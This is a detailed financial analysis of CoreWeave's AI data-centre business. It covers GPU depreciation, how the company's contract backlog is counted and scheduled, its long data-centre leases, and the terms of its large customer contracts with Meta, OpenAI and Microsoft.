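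In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) also separates these issues. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn a poor return on it, and an old chip that still works doesn't prove the accounting is right.

The critics' better argument is about when the expense is recorded. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, doesn't think six years is too long, but thinks equal annual charges don't reflect that a GPU earns most of its money early. Cooper has a related complaint that US rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of a large asset separately. If GPUs age faster than the equipment around them, using one average life for everything can make depreciation too low in the early years.

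CoreWeave's fixed-price contracts hide most of the chips' fall in value for a while. The customer pays the same in year four as in year one, even if the market rent for those chips has collapsed, so depreciating the chips by the same amount each year matches the steady revenue. When the contract ends, the fall in value shows up all at once.

### Few chips break

Physical failure is a weak reason to expect the chips to have short lives. At NCSA, a supercomputing centre in Illinois, staff replaced 0.36% of A100 chips and 0.82% of the newer H100s a year, according to Zeoli. The H100 rate comes from 608 cards over only 146 days, which works out at two replacements, so it can't be used to predict how they will fare in year five. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 older V100 chips at more than 80% utilisation for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them produced a double-bit memory error,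 a serious kind of fault.

Some people cite a much higher failure rate, about 9% a year, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Faults in GPUs and their memory stopped that training 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interrupted jobs, and that a restart clears most memory errors without anyone replacing a card.

Cloud companies have also kept old chips in service for a long time. By Zeoli's count, Google retired the P100 nine years after its launch and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, in neither case because the chips had stopped working. But those periods start at launch, so a V100 that Microsoft bought three years later would have served for only five. They also apply only to the last chips still in service, and are little guide to how much rent the chips earned towards the end.

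### When the first contract ends

CoreWeave's contracts average about five years, and a five-year contract provides payments for all but the last year of a chip's six-year life. This protects CoreWeave far more than a company that rents chips by the hour, though the sixth year still matters.

Over its five-year contract, the invented cluster takes in $1 billion and spends $200 million on running costs. If the company repays the loan in equal yearly instalments, it pays $150 million in interest. After $500 million of depreciation, it reports a profit before tax of $150 million and still has $100 million of machines on its books. If nobody rents them again, the company must write off that $100 million, which erases two-thirds of the profit it reported.

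Half the cost of the machines would still be on the books when a three-year contract expired. An average contract length of five years can include quite a few three-year contracts, so the average alone isn't enough to tell how much CoreWeave depends on renting out the same chips twice.

CoreWeave recorded no material impairments from 2023 to 2025, but that doesn't settle how long the chips will last either, because the accounting test is lenient for equipment under contract. The test compares book value with the cash a company expects the equipment to bring in, without discounting later payments. After three years, the cluster's machines have a book value of $300 million, and the last two years of the contract will bring in $320 million after running costs. The machines therefore pass the test, even if they will be worthless when the contract ends.

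Selling the chips is not much of an alternative. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *The Second Contract* (2026) that CoreWeave's credit agreements bar it from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, and that operators rarely move a rack after installing it. The used market is also thin, as Rajgopal says, so quoted resale prices can mislead. The machines' value therefore depends mainly on the second contract. CoreWeave would accept any price that beats leaving a powered rack idle, and the customer won't pay more than it would spend to produce the same computing itself.

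Cape Fear Advisors urges caution with the first renewal figures, because CoreWeave and the customer may have other dealings. Microsoft, for example, is both CoreWeave's largest customer and a competitor. A customer might renew its contract for old chips at a generous price while getting a discount on new ones, and the renewal price would then be a poor guide to what the old chips could earn from anyone else.

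In May 2026 there was little evidence about renewals. Agrawal told analysts that CoreWeave had contracted more than 75% of the revenue rate it was aiming for at the end of 2027, excluding renewals that customers hadn't yet exercised. He didn't say how many expired contracts customers had renewed, or at what price. Lenders' agreements also assume a six-year life for the chips, with no scrap value at the end, which is slightly reassuring. But lenders rely on the first contract for most of their repayment, so what the chips earn in year six matters less to them than to shareholders.

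### Rising rents for old chips

CoreWeave's main answer to the critics was that rents on old chips were rising. In the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Intrator said average prices for its A100, H100, H200 and L40 chips had all risen from the previous quarter. The A100 dates from 2020 and the H100 from 2022, and CoreWeave had sold out of both.

Intrator's explanation was that customers train models on the newest chips and then move the older ones to inference, running finished models to answer users' requests. CoreWeave estimates from the power its customers' machines draw that inference now takes more than half of its computing. Rajgopal reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar case in November 2026, saying that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

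This is evidence against the fastest estimates of how quickly chips become obsolete. If rents reliably halved every two years, nobody would be paying more for a chip design nearly six years old. But this is a seller's account of its own prices, and Intrator gave no dollar figures. Rents could have been recovering from a deep fall in 2025 or rising from an already high level, which would have very different implications for a chip bought in 2023. The average price can also rise without any customer paying more for the same deal, if CoreWeave sells more of its capacity on short terms, which may cost more per hour.

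Even an accurate price index would mostly show what old chips are worth during a shortage. That is useful for contracts expiring in 2026, when CoreWeave can rent the machines out again while supply is tight. But the servers it installed in early 2026 won't reach their sixth year until 2031. They will then compete with several newer generations, and with far more chips their own age than the A100s do in 2026, because the industry bought so many at the same time.

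The value of old chips also depends on what is in short supply. Intrator listed labour, memory and storage as constraints alongside power. When memory is scarce, new servers are expensive and hard to get, which supports the price of old ones. If manufacturers catch up but electricity remains scarce, old servers lose value, because their chips take up power that newer ones could use to do much more work. Rents for old chips could then fall even while demand for AI computing is growing.

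The hypothetical cluster would need a second contract paying $140 million, or 70% of the original rent, to earn back its last $100 million in year six alone. CoreWeave's May figures don't show whether its older chips were renting for more or less than 70% of their original price.

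## How the $99.4 billion backlog is counted and what must be built to earn it

Because of its contracts, CoreWeave doesn't yet have to find out what its old chips are worth. The contracts are also the main argument for tolerating its losses. On 31 March 2026, CoreWeave had a backlog of $99.4 billion in contracted future revenue, about twelve times its annualised first-quarter revenue. Customers will owe much of that only once CoreWeave opens data centres that weren't yet running on that date.

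### What counts as backlog

Nearly all of the backlog is remaining performance obligations, which came to $98.8 billion in CoreWeave's quarterly report. A company calculates these by subtracting the value of what it has already delivered from the price of its signed contracts. CoreWeave also deducts revenue it may lose through late delivery, credits it may owe for poor service, and capacity that a customer has reserved but CoreWeave has the right to resell. It estimates these deductions from past experience and the details of each contract.

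The other $0.6 billion is further revenue that CoreWeave expects to earn under committed contracts. The company doesn't itemise it, but it presumably covers revenue that the accounting standard doesn't yet allow in the first part. This second part, which CoreWeave defines itself, was much larger in September 2025. The backlog was then $55.6 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025), and Intrator put remaining performance obligations at about $50 billion on CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

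CoreWeave describes both parts as "subject to the satisfaction of delivery and availability of service requirements", so it has to open the capacity and then keep it running. It previously lacked enough power for one customer's project and had to give that customer service credits. In worse cases, a customer may be able to end the contract and reclaim prepaid money.

The backlog also includes some services that customers have already paid for or been billed for. Subtracting the $7.5 billion of deferred revenue leaves roughly $91 billion to bill.

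### A gap of about $5 billion

CoreWeave started the year with a backlog of $66.8 billion. Intrator told analysts in May that customers had signed "more than $40 billion" of new commitments during the quarter, and the company earned $2.1 billion of revenue. That implies a closing backlog of at least $104.7 billion, which is $5.3 billion more than the $99.4 billion CoreWeave reported. CoreWeave doesn't disclose the cause of the difference, and its quarterly report doesn't reconcile the opening and closing figures.

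Some of the gap could come from how CoreWeave counts new business. Meta's order, the largest of the quarter, commits Meta to pay "up to approximately $21 billion", and the backlog may include less than the maximum. Some new orders may also have replaced amounts already in the backlog. If a customer placed a firm order for something the backlog already included as an estimate, CoreWeave could announce the whole order as new even though the total rose by less. The backlog's second part has shrunk since September, which is consistent with that.

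A more worrying possibility is that older contracts dropped out of the backlog. One clue is that CoreWeave moved $1.3 billion of prepayments from deferred revenue to customer liabilities, a line it doesn't define. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *CoreWeave* that most of this money came from long-term deferred revenue and went into liabilities due within a year. In *What CoreWeave’s $1.3 Billion deferred revenue reclassification might be telling us*, Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) point to an accounting rule that could explain the move. If a customer can cancel part of a contract without penalty, its prepayment for that part counts as potentially refundable, and the related revenue no longer belongs in remaining performance obligations. If the right to cancel later lapses, the money can go back into deferred revenue.

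CoreWeave's prepayments have averaged 15% to 25% of contract value, so $1.3 billion would normally correspond to contracts worth $5.2 billion to $8.7 billion. The $5.3 billion gap falls just inside that range, which suggests the two figures may be linked. But the average is a weak guide to any one contract, and a customer might be able to cancel only some of the years it had signed for. By 30 June the footnotes no longer included the customer liabilities line, again without an explanation.

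CoreWeave disclosed more about a transfer later in the year. In a November note, also titled *CoreWeave*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reported that the company had moved another $1.9 billion out of deferred revenue in the third quarter "as contracts became cancellable". The first transfer is therefore more likely to have the same explanation, but this doesn't show that the contracts involved account for the gap.

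The backlog grew by $34.7 billion before subtracting the quarter's revenue. That figure is a safer measure of what the quarter added than the $40 billion Intrator announced.

### When the revenue is due

CoreWeave expects to recognise 36% of its remaining performance obligations within 24 months and another 39% in the two years after that. Agrawal applied the same percentages to the whole backlog, which gives the following schedule.

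| Period | Share of backlog | Amount ($bn) | Average per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2028 | 36% | 35.8 | 17.9 |
| April 2028 to March 2030 | 39% | 38.8 | 19.4 |
| April 2030 to March 2033 | 25% | 24.8 | 8.3 |

Of the backlog, $74.6 billion is due within four years. Agrawal called the backlog "near-term weighted", but slightly more of it falls in years three and four than in the first two, because much of the capacity wouldn't open until late 2026 or 2027.

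CoreWeave's targets require more revenue than the amount in the first row. It states them as annualised revenue, or run rate, which is a short period's revenue scaled up to a full year. First-quarter revenue was equivalent to $8.3 billion a year. CoreWeave aimed to reach $18 billion to $19 billion by the end of 2026 and more than $30 billion by the end of 2027.

Suppose CoreWeave meets the middle of its 2026 revenue forecast and ends the year at an annual revenue rate of $18.5 billion, and that the rate then climbs evenly to $30 billion during 2027 and stays there until March 2028.

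| | Revenue ($bn) |
|---|---|
| April to December 2026 | 10.4 |
| 2027 | 24.3 |
| January to March 2028 | 7.5 |
| Total over 24 months | 42.2 |
| Backlog due in the same period | 35.8 |
| Still to sign, renew or bring forward | 6.4 |

The backlog covers about 85% of the revenue on this path. CoreWeave could close some of the gap by opening sites early, which would bring contracted revenue forward, or through short-term sales and renewals. The rest would have to come from new contracts. If growth came mainly at the end of 2027, the gap would be smaller.

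The schedule in the filing seems to fit Agrawal's statement that more than 75% of the $30 billion target rate was already under contract. If the rate rose only to $22.5 billion, 75% of the target, by the end of 2027, revenue over the 24 months would be about $36.5 billion, close to the $35.8 billion due from the backlog.

The missing quarter of the 2027 target is worth about $7.5 billion a year, or $37.5 billion over a typical five-year contract. CoreWeave had just signed about that much in three months, so finding buyers looked feasible. Its backlog was about $104 billion at the end of June, and it had added more than $25 billion of commitments by early August, according to CoreWeave (2026). But a contract counts towards the target only if CoreWeave can install the machines by December 2027.

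Keeping revenue at that level would also be hard. The backlog provides an average of $19.4 billion a year from April 2028 to March 2030, less than the $22.5 billion annual rate customers had contracted for at the end of 2027. Older contracts will presumably be expiring by then. To stay at $30 billion, CoreWeave would need to get more than a third of its revenue from renewals and contracts it hadn't signed by March 2026, so the rents for older chips would begin to matter.

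### From 1 gigawatt to 3.5

At the end of March CoreWeave had just over 1 gigawatt of active power across 49 data centres, according to its *1Q26 Results* (2026). In 2022 it had about 10 megawatts. It had contracted for more than 3.5 gigawatts in total, including over 400 megawatts added during the quarter, all through long-term leases. It expected the "substantial majority" to be running by the end of 2027 and was aiming for more than 8 gigawatts by 2030.

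Active power grew by about 50 megawatts a month in the first quarter. To reach 1.7 gigawatts by December, it would have to grow by nearly 80 a month. Opening the remaining 1.8 gigawatts during 2027 would then require adding 150 a month.

In the second quarter, at least, CoreWeave built that fast. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026) reports that active power rose by nearly 500 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts. That increase was more than two-thirds of what CoreWeave had needed to add over the rest of the year. Revenue grew by only 24% while power grew by almost 50%, probably because many of the sites opened too late in the quarter to earn much.

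Revenue per megawatt has to rise too. In the first quarter, CoreWeave's annualized revenue was about $9 million per active megawatt. To reach a run rate of $18.5 billion on 1.7 gigawatts, it would need nearly $11 million per megawatt. At that level, a $30 billion run rate would require about 2.8 gigawatts. At the first-quarter level, it would require 3.3 gigawatts, almost all the power CoreWeave had contracted for. But newer contracts appear to be priced considerably higher, so the company may be able to reach its target with less power. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave said in November that four- and five-year contracts were priced at $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year.

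CoreWeave had not sold all of this capacity. Nehal Chokshi, an analyst at Northland, estimated on the May call that a $100 billion backlog would fill about 2 gigawatts, leaving roughly 1.4 gigawatts for other customers. Intrator didn't dispute the estimate or offer his own. He agreed that CoreWeave could "allocate" capacity among customers rather than have to look for them.

Intrator's description of CoreWeave as a "success-based company" is therefore accurate for its server orders but less accurate for its buildings and electricity. In its quarterly report, CoreWeave warns that it expects to commit substantial resources to potential new sites, including long-term power contracts, before it has customers for them. If demand weakened, it could avoid buying the chips but would still owe the rent.

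### Bringing a site into service

CoreWeave usually leases a building before it has power, and sometimes before it is built. The landlord needs its own financing, permits, a grid connection, construction workers and equipment such as switchboards and breakers. The landlord then hands over what the industry calls a powered shell, a building with electricity but no customer equipment.

Intrator divides a build-out into power, cooling, networking, servers and the software that makes them work together. CoreWeave hands the tested GPUs to the customer one data hall at a time and begins to record revenue only after each handover. Tal Liani of Bank of America asked whether revenue would rise in steps as CoreWeave finished large blocks of capacity. Agrawal's description implies that it would, but the steps should partly even out because about 50 sites are at different stages.

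CoreWeave needs one to two months to fit out a shell, which is short compared with the construction before it, so the most serious delays are likely to occur while the landlord is still in charge. Those delays mainly cost CoreWeave revenue, since rent and power costs generally start at the handover. If the servers are late after that, CoreWeave also pays for an empty building.

CoreWeave expected to open its first self-developed site later in 2026. Developing its own sites gives it more control over the schedule but makes it responsible for construction, in which it has little experience. By the end of March it owned 20% of the Kenilworth joint venture and estimated it might have to provide up to $200 million more if the venture couldn't borrow enough. During the quarter it also committed up to $1.2 billion to two other joint ventures, each of which was to develop a data centre.

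### Late buildings

A delay involving one outside developer led CoreWeave to lower its 2025 forecasts in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company cut its revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. It lowered its capital expenditure forecast far more, from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. CoreWeave's first-quarter figures suggest that it counts equipment as capital expenditure only when the equipment enters service. If so, a late building can push billions of dollars of capital expenditure into the next year even when the servers have already arrived.

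The affected customer agreed to a later schedule and a later end date, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. Some of CoreWeave's agreements have fixed end dates. Meta's new capacity is available until 20 December 2032, and one of OpenAI's orders runs until 31 May 2031. If the hypothetical cluster had a five-year contract with a fixed end date, opening six months late would reduce its $1 billion of revenue by $100 million. With an extension, it would receive the full amount later, but the machines it rented out in the final months would be older.

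A delay may therefore hardly affect the backlog at first. CoreWeave deducts the revenue it expects to lose to late delivery, but it deducts nothing if it expects the customer to extend the contract. Investors would see the problem sooner in active power or quarterly revenue.

The evidence of delays in 2026 is less direct. Late delivery is one reason a customer may gain the right to cancel, so the prepayments that CoreWeave moved during the year could be a sign of late sites. CoreWeave hasn't publicly linked them to any site, and by late November it had disclosed no refunds or terminations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Active power also increased greatly in the second quarter, which suggests that any delays were not widespread then.

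However, the $8.5 billion loan that CoreWeave arranged in March 2026 sets delivery requirements for each data centre. If a site misses its deadline, repayments can begin early, possibly before the site has earned enough to cover them.

Other companies have also had trouble with construction schedules. In September 2026 Oracle sent a notice to the developer of its Jupiter campus in New Mexico, seeking to defer payments if the site wasn't ready in 2028, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Oracle said such notices alone don't mean a project is late. Even so, the Financial Times reported that $18 billion of loans tied to the campus were quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar.

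### Leases that outlast the customers

CoreWeave's balance sheet shows only a small part of the rent it has agreed to pay. Under accounting rules, a lease becomes a liability when the tenant can start using the building, and CoreWeave couldn't yet use many of the buildings it had leased.

| Lease commitments, 31 March 2026 | Future payments ($bn) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Operating leases already begun | 17.0 | 11 years left on average |
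| Leases signed but not begun | 40.7 | 5 to 16 years, starting 2026–2029 |
| One further site with 525 megawatts | 18.7–19.6 | 16 years |
| Other sites with 363 megawatts | No estimate | Power due 2026–2028 |

The rent in the first row appears on the balance sheet as a liability of $10.1 billion, because accounting rules discount payments that are years away. The first three rows total about $77 billion of rent that CoreWeave had committed to pay. CoreWeave gives no figure for the last row because the rent depends partly on what the landlords spend on construction. If those sites cost as much per megawatt as the 525-megawatt site and had leases of the same length, they would add about $13 billion.

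The total rent covers up to 16 years and the contracted revenue no more than seven, so comparing that total with the $99.4 billion backlog makes CoreWeave's position look worse than it is. The 525-megawatt site allows a fairer comparison. Its rent is about $1.2 billion a year, or a little under $2.3 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the $9 million that CoreWeave was earning per megawatt. CoreWeave can afford that rent while a customer is paying, though it also has to cover electricity, depreciation and interest.

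The harder problem is that CoreWeave's data centre leases outlast its customer contracts. New contracts run for about five years on average, while the leases run for 12 to 15 years, according to Measured AI's reading of landlords' filings, cited by Cape Fear Advisors. Of the rent due on operating leases that had already begun, 58% falls after 2030. Only a quarter of the backlog falls after March 2030, and none of it after March 2033.

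CoreWeave has good reasons to accept long leases. Landlords need them to borrow for construction, and the leases also secure electricity that might be much harder to find later. If power remains scarce, a building with a grid connection could be more valuable in 2031 than in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors notes that CoreWeave also has the right to terminate at some sites.

If one customer rented the whole 525-megawatt site for five years and then left, CoreWeave would still owe about $13 billion in rent over the remaining 11 years. It would need roughly two more five-year contracts to fill the lease, and it would probably have to buy new servers for each contract because it expects its servers to last six years.

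## The Meta agreement, the other large customers and their contract terms

CoreWeave won't need new contracts for most of those data centers before the early 2030s. Until then, it depends on a handful of large customers. At the end of March 2026, Meta was probably the largest by contract value.

### Meta's $21 billion order

Meta signed its new order on 31 March, the last day of the quarter, and CoreWeave announced it on 9 April. The order therefore counts towards the first-quarter backlog, which would have been about $78 billion without it, but it brought in no revenue that quarter.

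According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the roughly $21 billion covers new capacity until 20 December 2032. It also covers, until 10 April 2032, capacity that Meta already had an option to take under an earlier order. CoreWeave didn't say how much is for each. Agrawal told analysts in May that prices had risen for every generation of chips up to Blackwell, Nvidia's latest in wide use, so if the option fixed a price in 2025, Meta may be paying less for the optional capacity than a new customer would.

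The new capacity starts in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits another $21 billion to CoreWeave* (2026). The order averages about $3.5 billion a year over six years, more than 40% of CoreWeave's annualised first-quarter revenue. CoreWeave plans to spread the machines over several unnamed locations and include some of the first systems built on Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Meta will use the machines for inference.

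Meta's earlier order, from September 2025, was worth up to $14.2 billion and gave Meta access to Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 systems. According to StorageNewsletter, this order contained the option. Together the two orders come to about $35.2 billion. Both fall under a December 2023 master services agreement that sets the general legal terms, while each order sets its own quantities and fees.

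### Why Meta rents

Meta has its own data centres and can borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave. Renting probably costs Meta more per chip than owning, because the rent has to cover CoreWeave's interest and profit margin.

Meta has offered little explanation. It didn't comment on the 2025 deal for Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025), which instead quotes Intrator: "They loved our infrastructure in earlier contracts and came back for more." Intrator was speaking as the supplier, but a second, larger order does suggest that Meta was satisfied.

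Meta most likely rents from CoreWeave for speed. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026) describes Meta as trying to catch up in the race to build more powerful models, and CoreWeave had already secured buildings and electricity. Renting also lets Meta leave in December 2032, whereas many of CoreWeave's leases run for years longer. Meta is presumably paying in part for the right to leave CoreWeave with the building and the old chips.

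Whether Meta renews may depend on which of these reasons matters more. If it rents mainly because it can't build fast enough, it will need CoreWeave less once its own sites open. If it values the flexibility, it may keep renting some of its capacity indefinitely. The two orders are consistent with either reason.

### The other large commitments

The table lists the largest commitments that CoreWeave has announced, with the maximum value of each.

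| Customer | Date | Value ($bn) | Disclosed details |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | 11.9 | OpenAI also received $350 million of CoreWeave shares |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | 4.0 | Expansion |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | 6.5 | For training new models |
| Meta | September 2025 | 14.2 | GB300 systems |
| Meta | March 2026 | 21.0 | To December 2032, including the exercised option |
| Jane Street | First quarter of 2026 | 6.0 | Addition to earlier commitments |
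| Anthropic | First quarter of 2026 | Undisclosed | Several years, several types of Nvidia chip |

OpenAI's three agreements with CoreWeave are worth as much as $22.4 billion in total (CoreWeave, 2025). The first, for $11.9 billion, included $350 million of CoreWeave stock for OpenAI. The stock worked like a discount, because CoreWeave subtracted its value and expected no more than $11.55 billion of revenue from the agreement. At the listing price of $40, $350 million was about 9 million shares. If OpenAI kept them, they were worth about $1.2 billion on the day before the first-quarter results, so the discount has cost CoreWeave's other shareholders more than the original $350 million.

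Anthropic's contract became public on 10 April. Intrator called it a "multibillion-dollar contract" in an interview, but the companies declined to give precise terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The chips will be in US data centres.

Jane Street, a trading firm that uses machine learning in its main business, also invested $1 billion in CoreWeave early in the second quarter. Intrator told analysts that financial firms, including newer customers such as Hudson River Trading, accounted for nearly $10 billion of the backlog. He said ten customers had each committed at least $1 billion.

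CoreWeave's results don't include a contract total for Microsoft, but older disclosures allow an estimate. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had $15.1 billion of remaining performance obligations, and one customer made up 85% of its backlog. That customer was almost certainly Microsoft, which would put Microsoft's contracts at about $12.8 billion. This fits CoreWeave's statement in early 2025 that Microsoft would make up less than half of its expected committed revenue once the first OpenAI agreement was included, since $12.8 billion is 48% of that total.

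Microsoft then accounted for about $3.4 billion of revenue in 2025. It would have had about $8.5 billion left under contract in March 2026 if it had signed nothing new since the end of 2024 and its share of first-quarter revenue matched the next calculation's estimate.

### Microsoft's revenue and Meta's backlog

CoreWeave identifies its largest customers only by letter in its quarterly report. Customer A provided 45% of first-quarter revenue, down from 72% a year earlier, and customer B provided 20%. No other customer reached 10%.

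Customer A must be Microsoft, the only customer that accounted for more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Customer A's 72% share of revenue in the first quarter of that year was worth about $707 million, which alone is 14% of full-year revenue. CoreWeave's revenue from Microsoft therefore grew by about a third, to $935 million in the first quarter of 2026, even though Microsoft's share of the total fell.

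Customer B is probably OpenAI. CoreWeave's revenue from it was about $416 million, up by at least $318 million from a year earlier. Existing customers contributed only about $416 million of CoreWeave's total growth, and Microsoft accounted for $228 million of that, which leaves about $188 million for the rest. Unless other existing customers cut their spending sharply, B must be one of the new customers. OpenAI signed its first agreement with CoreWeave in March 2025, while Meta had been under contract since 2023.

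One customer's payments can have a large effect on CoreWeave's cash. Microsoft owed it about $2.2 billion at the end of December and $830 million at the end of March. This $1.3 billion drop was larger than the drop in the total owed by all customers. Much of the quarter's strong operating cash flow therefore came from Microsoft paying its bills. Another customer, C, owed about $470 million even though it brought in less than $208 million of revenue, probably because CoreWeave had billed it in advance.

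The backlog has a different customer mix. The shares below are approximate because they use the announced maximum for Meta and OpenAI and the estimate above for Microsoft.

| Customer | Share of Q1 2026 revenue | Approximate share of backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 45% | 9%, plus any orders since 2024 |
| OpenAI | Probably 20% | Up to 23% |
| Meta | Probably under 10% | Up to 35% |

CoreWeave has become less dependent on Microsoft, a change it has described as diversification. But Meta and OpenAI together could make up well over half of the backlog. If both contracts run as planned, CoreWeave will depend heavily on these two customers instead, and OpenAI is financially weaker than Microsoft.

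### The claim that weaker AI companies are under 30%

The value of a take-or-pay contract depends on the customer's ability to pay. On the May call, Agrawal said "non-investment-grade AI-native companies and foundation labs" now represented less than 30% of the backlog. Rating agencies give investment-grade ratings to borrowers they consider fairly unlikely to default.

Thirty percent of $99.4 billion is $29.8 billion. Subtracting OpenAI's $22.4 billion leaves about $7 billion for Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and every other AI company without such a rating. That looks barely enough, since Anthropic's contract alone is worth billions of dollars.

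However, CoreWeave probably counts less than the full $22.4 billion in its backlog. In November 2025 it said that no customer exceeded 35% of its $55.6 billion backlog, or about $19.5 billion. OpenAI had already signed all three agreements by then, and it provided less than 10% of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, so it could have used up at most about $500 million of them. Even after allowing for the shares, CoreWeave must have left roughly $2 billion of the announced maximum out of the backlog. If so, the other AI companies could have about $10 billion between them, which makes Agrawal's figure easier to believe.

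Adding up the other customers' orders is less conclusive. If AI companies without strong ratings make up under 30% of the backlog, other customers must account for at least $69.6 billion. Meta's two orders, the financial firms and the estimate for Microsoft total about $54 billion. The remaining $16 billion would have to come from orders CoreWeave hasn't itemised. New Microsoft orders could account for much of it, but the published figures don't confirm this.

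The claim also covers only AI companies, so it doesn't mean that more than 70% of the backlog comes from investment-grade customers. It excludes trading firms, whatever their credit rating. If none of the financial firms had an investment-grade rating, customers without one could account for close to 40% of the backlog.

### When a customer can stop paying

CoreWeave has published redacted versions of its master agreements with Meta and OpenAI. Neither customer has a general right to end its agreement because it no longer needs the computers, but either party to each agreement can end it if the other commits a material breach and doesn't fix it in time, or enters insolvency proceedings.

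The terms differ in other ways, which CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta and CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI set out as follows.

| Situation | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave commits a material breach and doesn't fix it | Meta can leave and get back prepaid fees for the remaining term | OpenAI can leave; the public text has no matching refund clause |
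| An event outside CoreWeave's control causes a long delay | After a redacted period, Meta can leave and get back all prepaid fees | After 30 days, OpenAI can end the affected order and get back unused prepaid fees |
| Fees for missing service during such an event | Stop after a redacted period | Stop immediately |
| The customer breaches and CoreWeave ends the agreement | Meta owes all remaining fees, minus what CoreWeave earns from the machines elsewhere | CoreWeave redacted what OpenAI owes for non-payment; income from the machines reduces it |

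Take-or-pay therefore protects CoreWeave well if a customer wants less computing. Suppose the hypothetical cluster's customer stops paying after two years, with $600 million left on its $1 billion contract. CoreWeave ends the contract and rents the machines to someone else for $120 million a year, or $360 million over the remaining three years. Under Meta's terms, the original customer would still owe the other $240 million, so CoreWeave would receive the full $600 million.

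This works for Meta because Meta can presumably pay. A customer that has run out of money can't make up the difference, and CoreWeave would receive only the market rent. To address this risk, the OpenAI agreement requires OpenAI to warn CoreWeave if OpenAI can't pay its fees or expects to be unable to within the next four months. CoreWeave redacted the terms for what happens after such a warning. CoreWeave must also make its best efforts to find another use for the machines, which limits what it can claim from OpenAI.

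The contracts protect CoreWeave less when it fails to deliver. A delay outside its control, known as force majeure, excuses it from liability but eventually lets the customer leave. Meta's agreement lists regional power shortages and labour problems among the possible causes. OpenAI's definition is stricter, since the event must be unforeseeable and have no reasonable workaround. A landlord's delay in finishing a building might not meet either definition, which could put CoreWeave in breach.

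Under both agreements, a party that ends the master agreement for cause also ends the orders under it. Read literally, this rule could let Meta end both of its orders over a serious enough failure on one, although a court might not consider a problem at one site a material breach of the whole agreement. Meta can also leave if one of its direct competitors buys CoreWeave.

An order takes precedence over the master agreements where the two conflict, so it could set firm delivery dates, penalties or extra rights to cancel. CoreWeave's April filing on the $21 billion order attached only the press release, so it doesn't include the terms that matter most if a site is late.

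Fortune reported that when a developer ran late in 2025, the affected customer accepted a new schedule and a later end date rather than leaving. Computing was scarce, so leaving would probably have meant waiting longer or paying more elsewhere. If rents fell, a customer paying above the market price could use a late delivery to demand a discount, even if it had no intention of leaving. CoreWeave's agreements are therefore likely to hold best when it could easily replace the customer.

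Cape Fear Advisors say that the customer holds the options and CoreWeave the obligations. That is fair for late or failed deliveries but overstated for capacity that is already running. The master agreement gives Meta no general right to hand back a working cluster. CoreWeave can also keep prepaid money to cover what a defaulting customer owes. Nvidia has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use, under a deal valued at $6.3 billion through 2032, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

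Under its agreement, Meta can't reasonably refuse to let CoreWeave transfer an order to an affiliate to finance it, provided the affiliate passes Meta's supplier checks. This makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow against Meta's promise to pay, as it planned to do again with its December loan.

### Prepayments that became cancellable

Refund rights matter because CoreWeave uses customers' prepayments to help fund construction. If a customer asks for its money back, CoreWeave may already have spent it on a building or servers that aren't yet generating revenue.

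CoreWeave moved $1.3 billion from deferred revenue to customer liabilities. Its first-quarter filing covers the change in a single sentence, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, and does not name any customer or contract. Most of the amount appears to be in other current liabilities, which rose from $162 million to $1,534 million.

Other customers kept paying in advance during the quarter, whatever happened to the older contracts. Deferred revenue fell by about $660 million, but CoreWeave moved $1.3 billion out of that balance and earned another $304 million of it by providing services, so it must have added about $900 million in new advance billings.

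The $1.3 billion had left customer liabilities by the end of June. It could have returned to deferred revenue if a right to cancel had lapsed, or CoreWeave could have refunded it or agreed with the customer to treat it as a loan. CoreWeave had reclassified a smaller customer deposit, of $230 million, as debt in the first quarter of 2025. The published accounts don't show which of these outcomes occurred, and their effects on CoreWeave's cash would be very different.

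CoreWeave did give a reason for the $1.9 billion transfer in the third quarter, saying it made the transfer "as contracts became cancellable". Customers had therefore gained a right to cancel, or already had one that CoreWeave hadn't counted. The right could have come from a missed delivery date or a cancellation window in the original contract. The phrase doesn't show which applied, whether the customers planned to cancel, or whether both transfers involved the same customers.

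CoreWeave usually collects 15% to 25% of a contract's value as a prepayment, so $1.9 billion would correspond to contracts worth about $7.6 billion to $12.7 billion. Those contracts would equal roughly 6% to 10% of the $132.5 billion backlog at the end of September, though CoreWeave may already have removed them from the backlog under the accounting rule for cancellable contracts.

Customers in general also didn't appear to be pulling back. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that customers advanced $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than CoreWeave's operating cash flow, and that the company expected another $9 billion of prepayments. This doesn't rule out trouble with particular contracts, because new customers may have been more willing to prepay than the ones with late sites.

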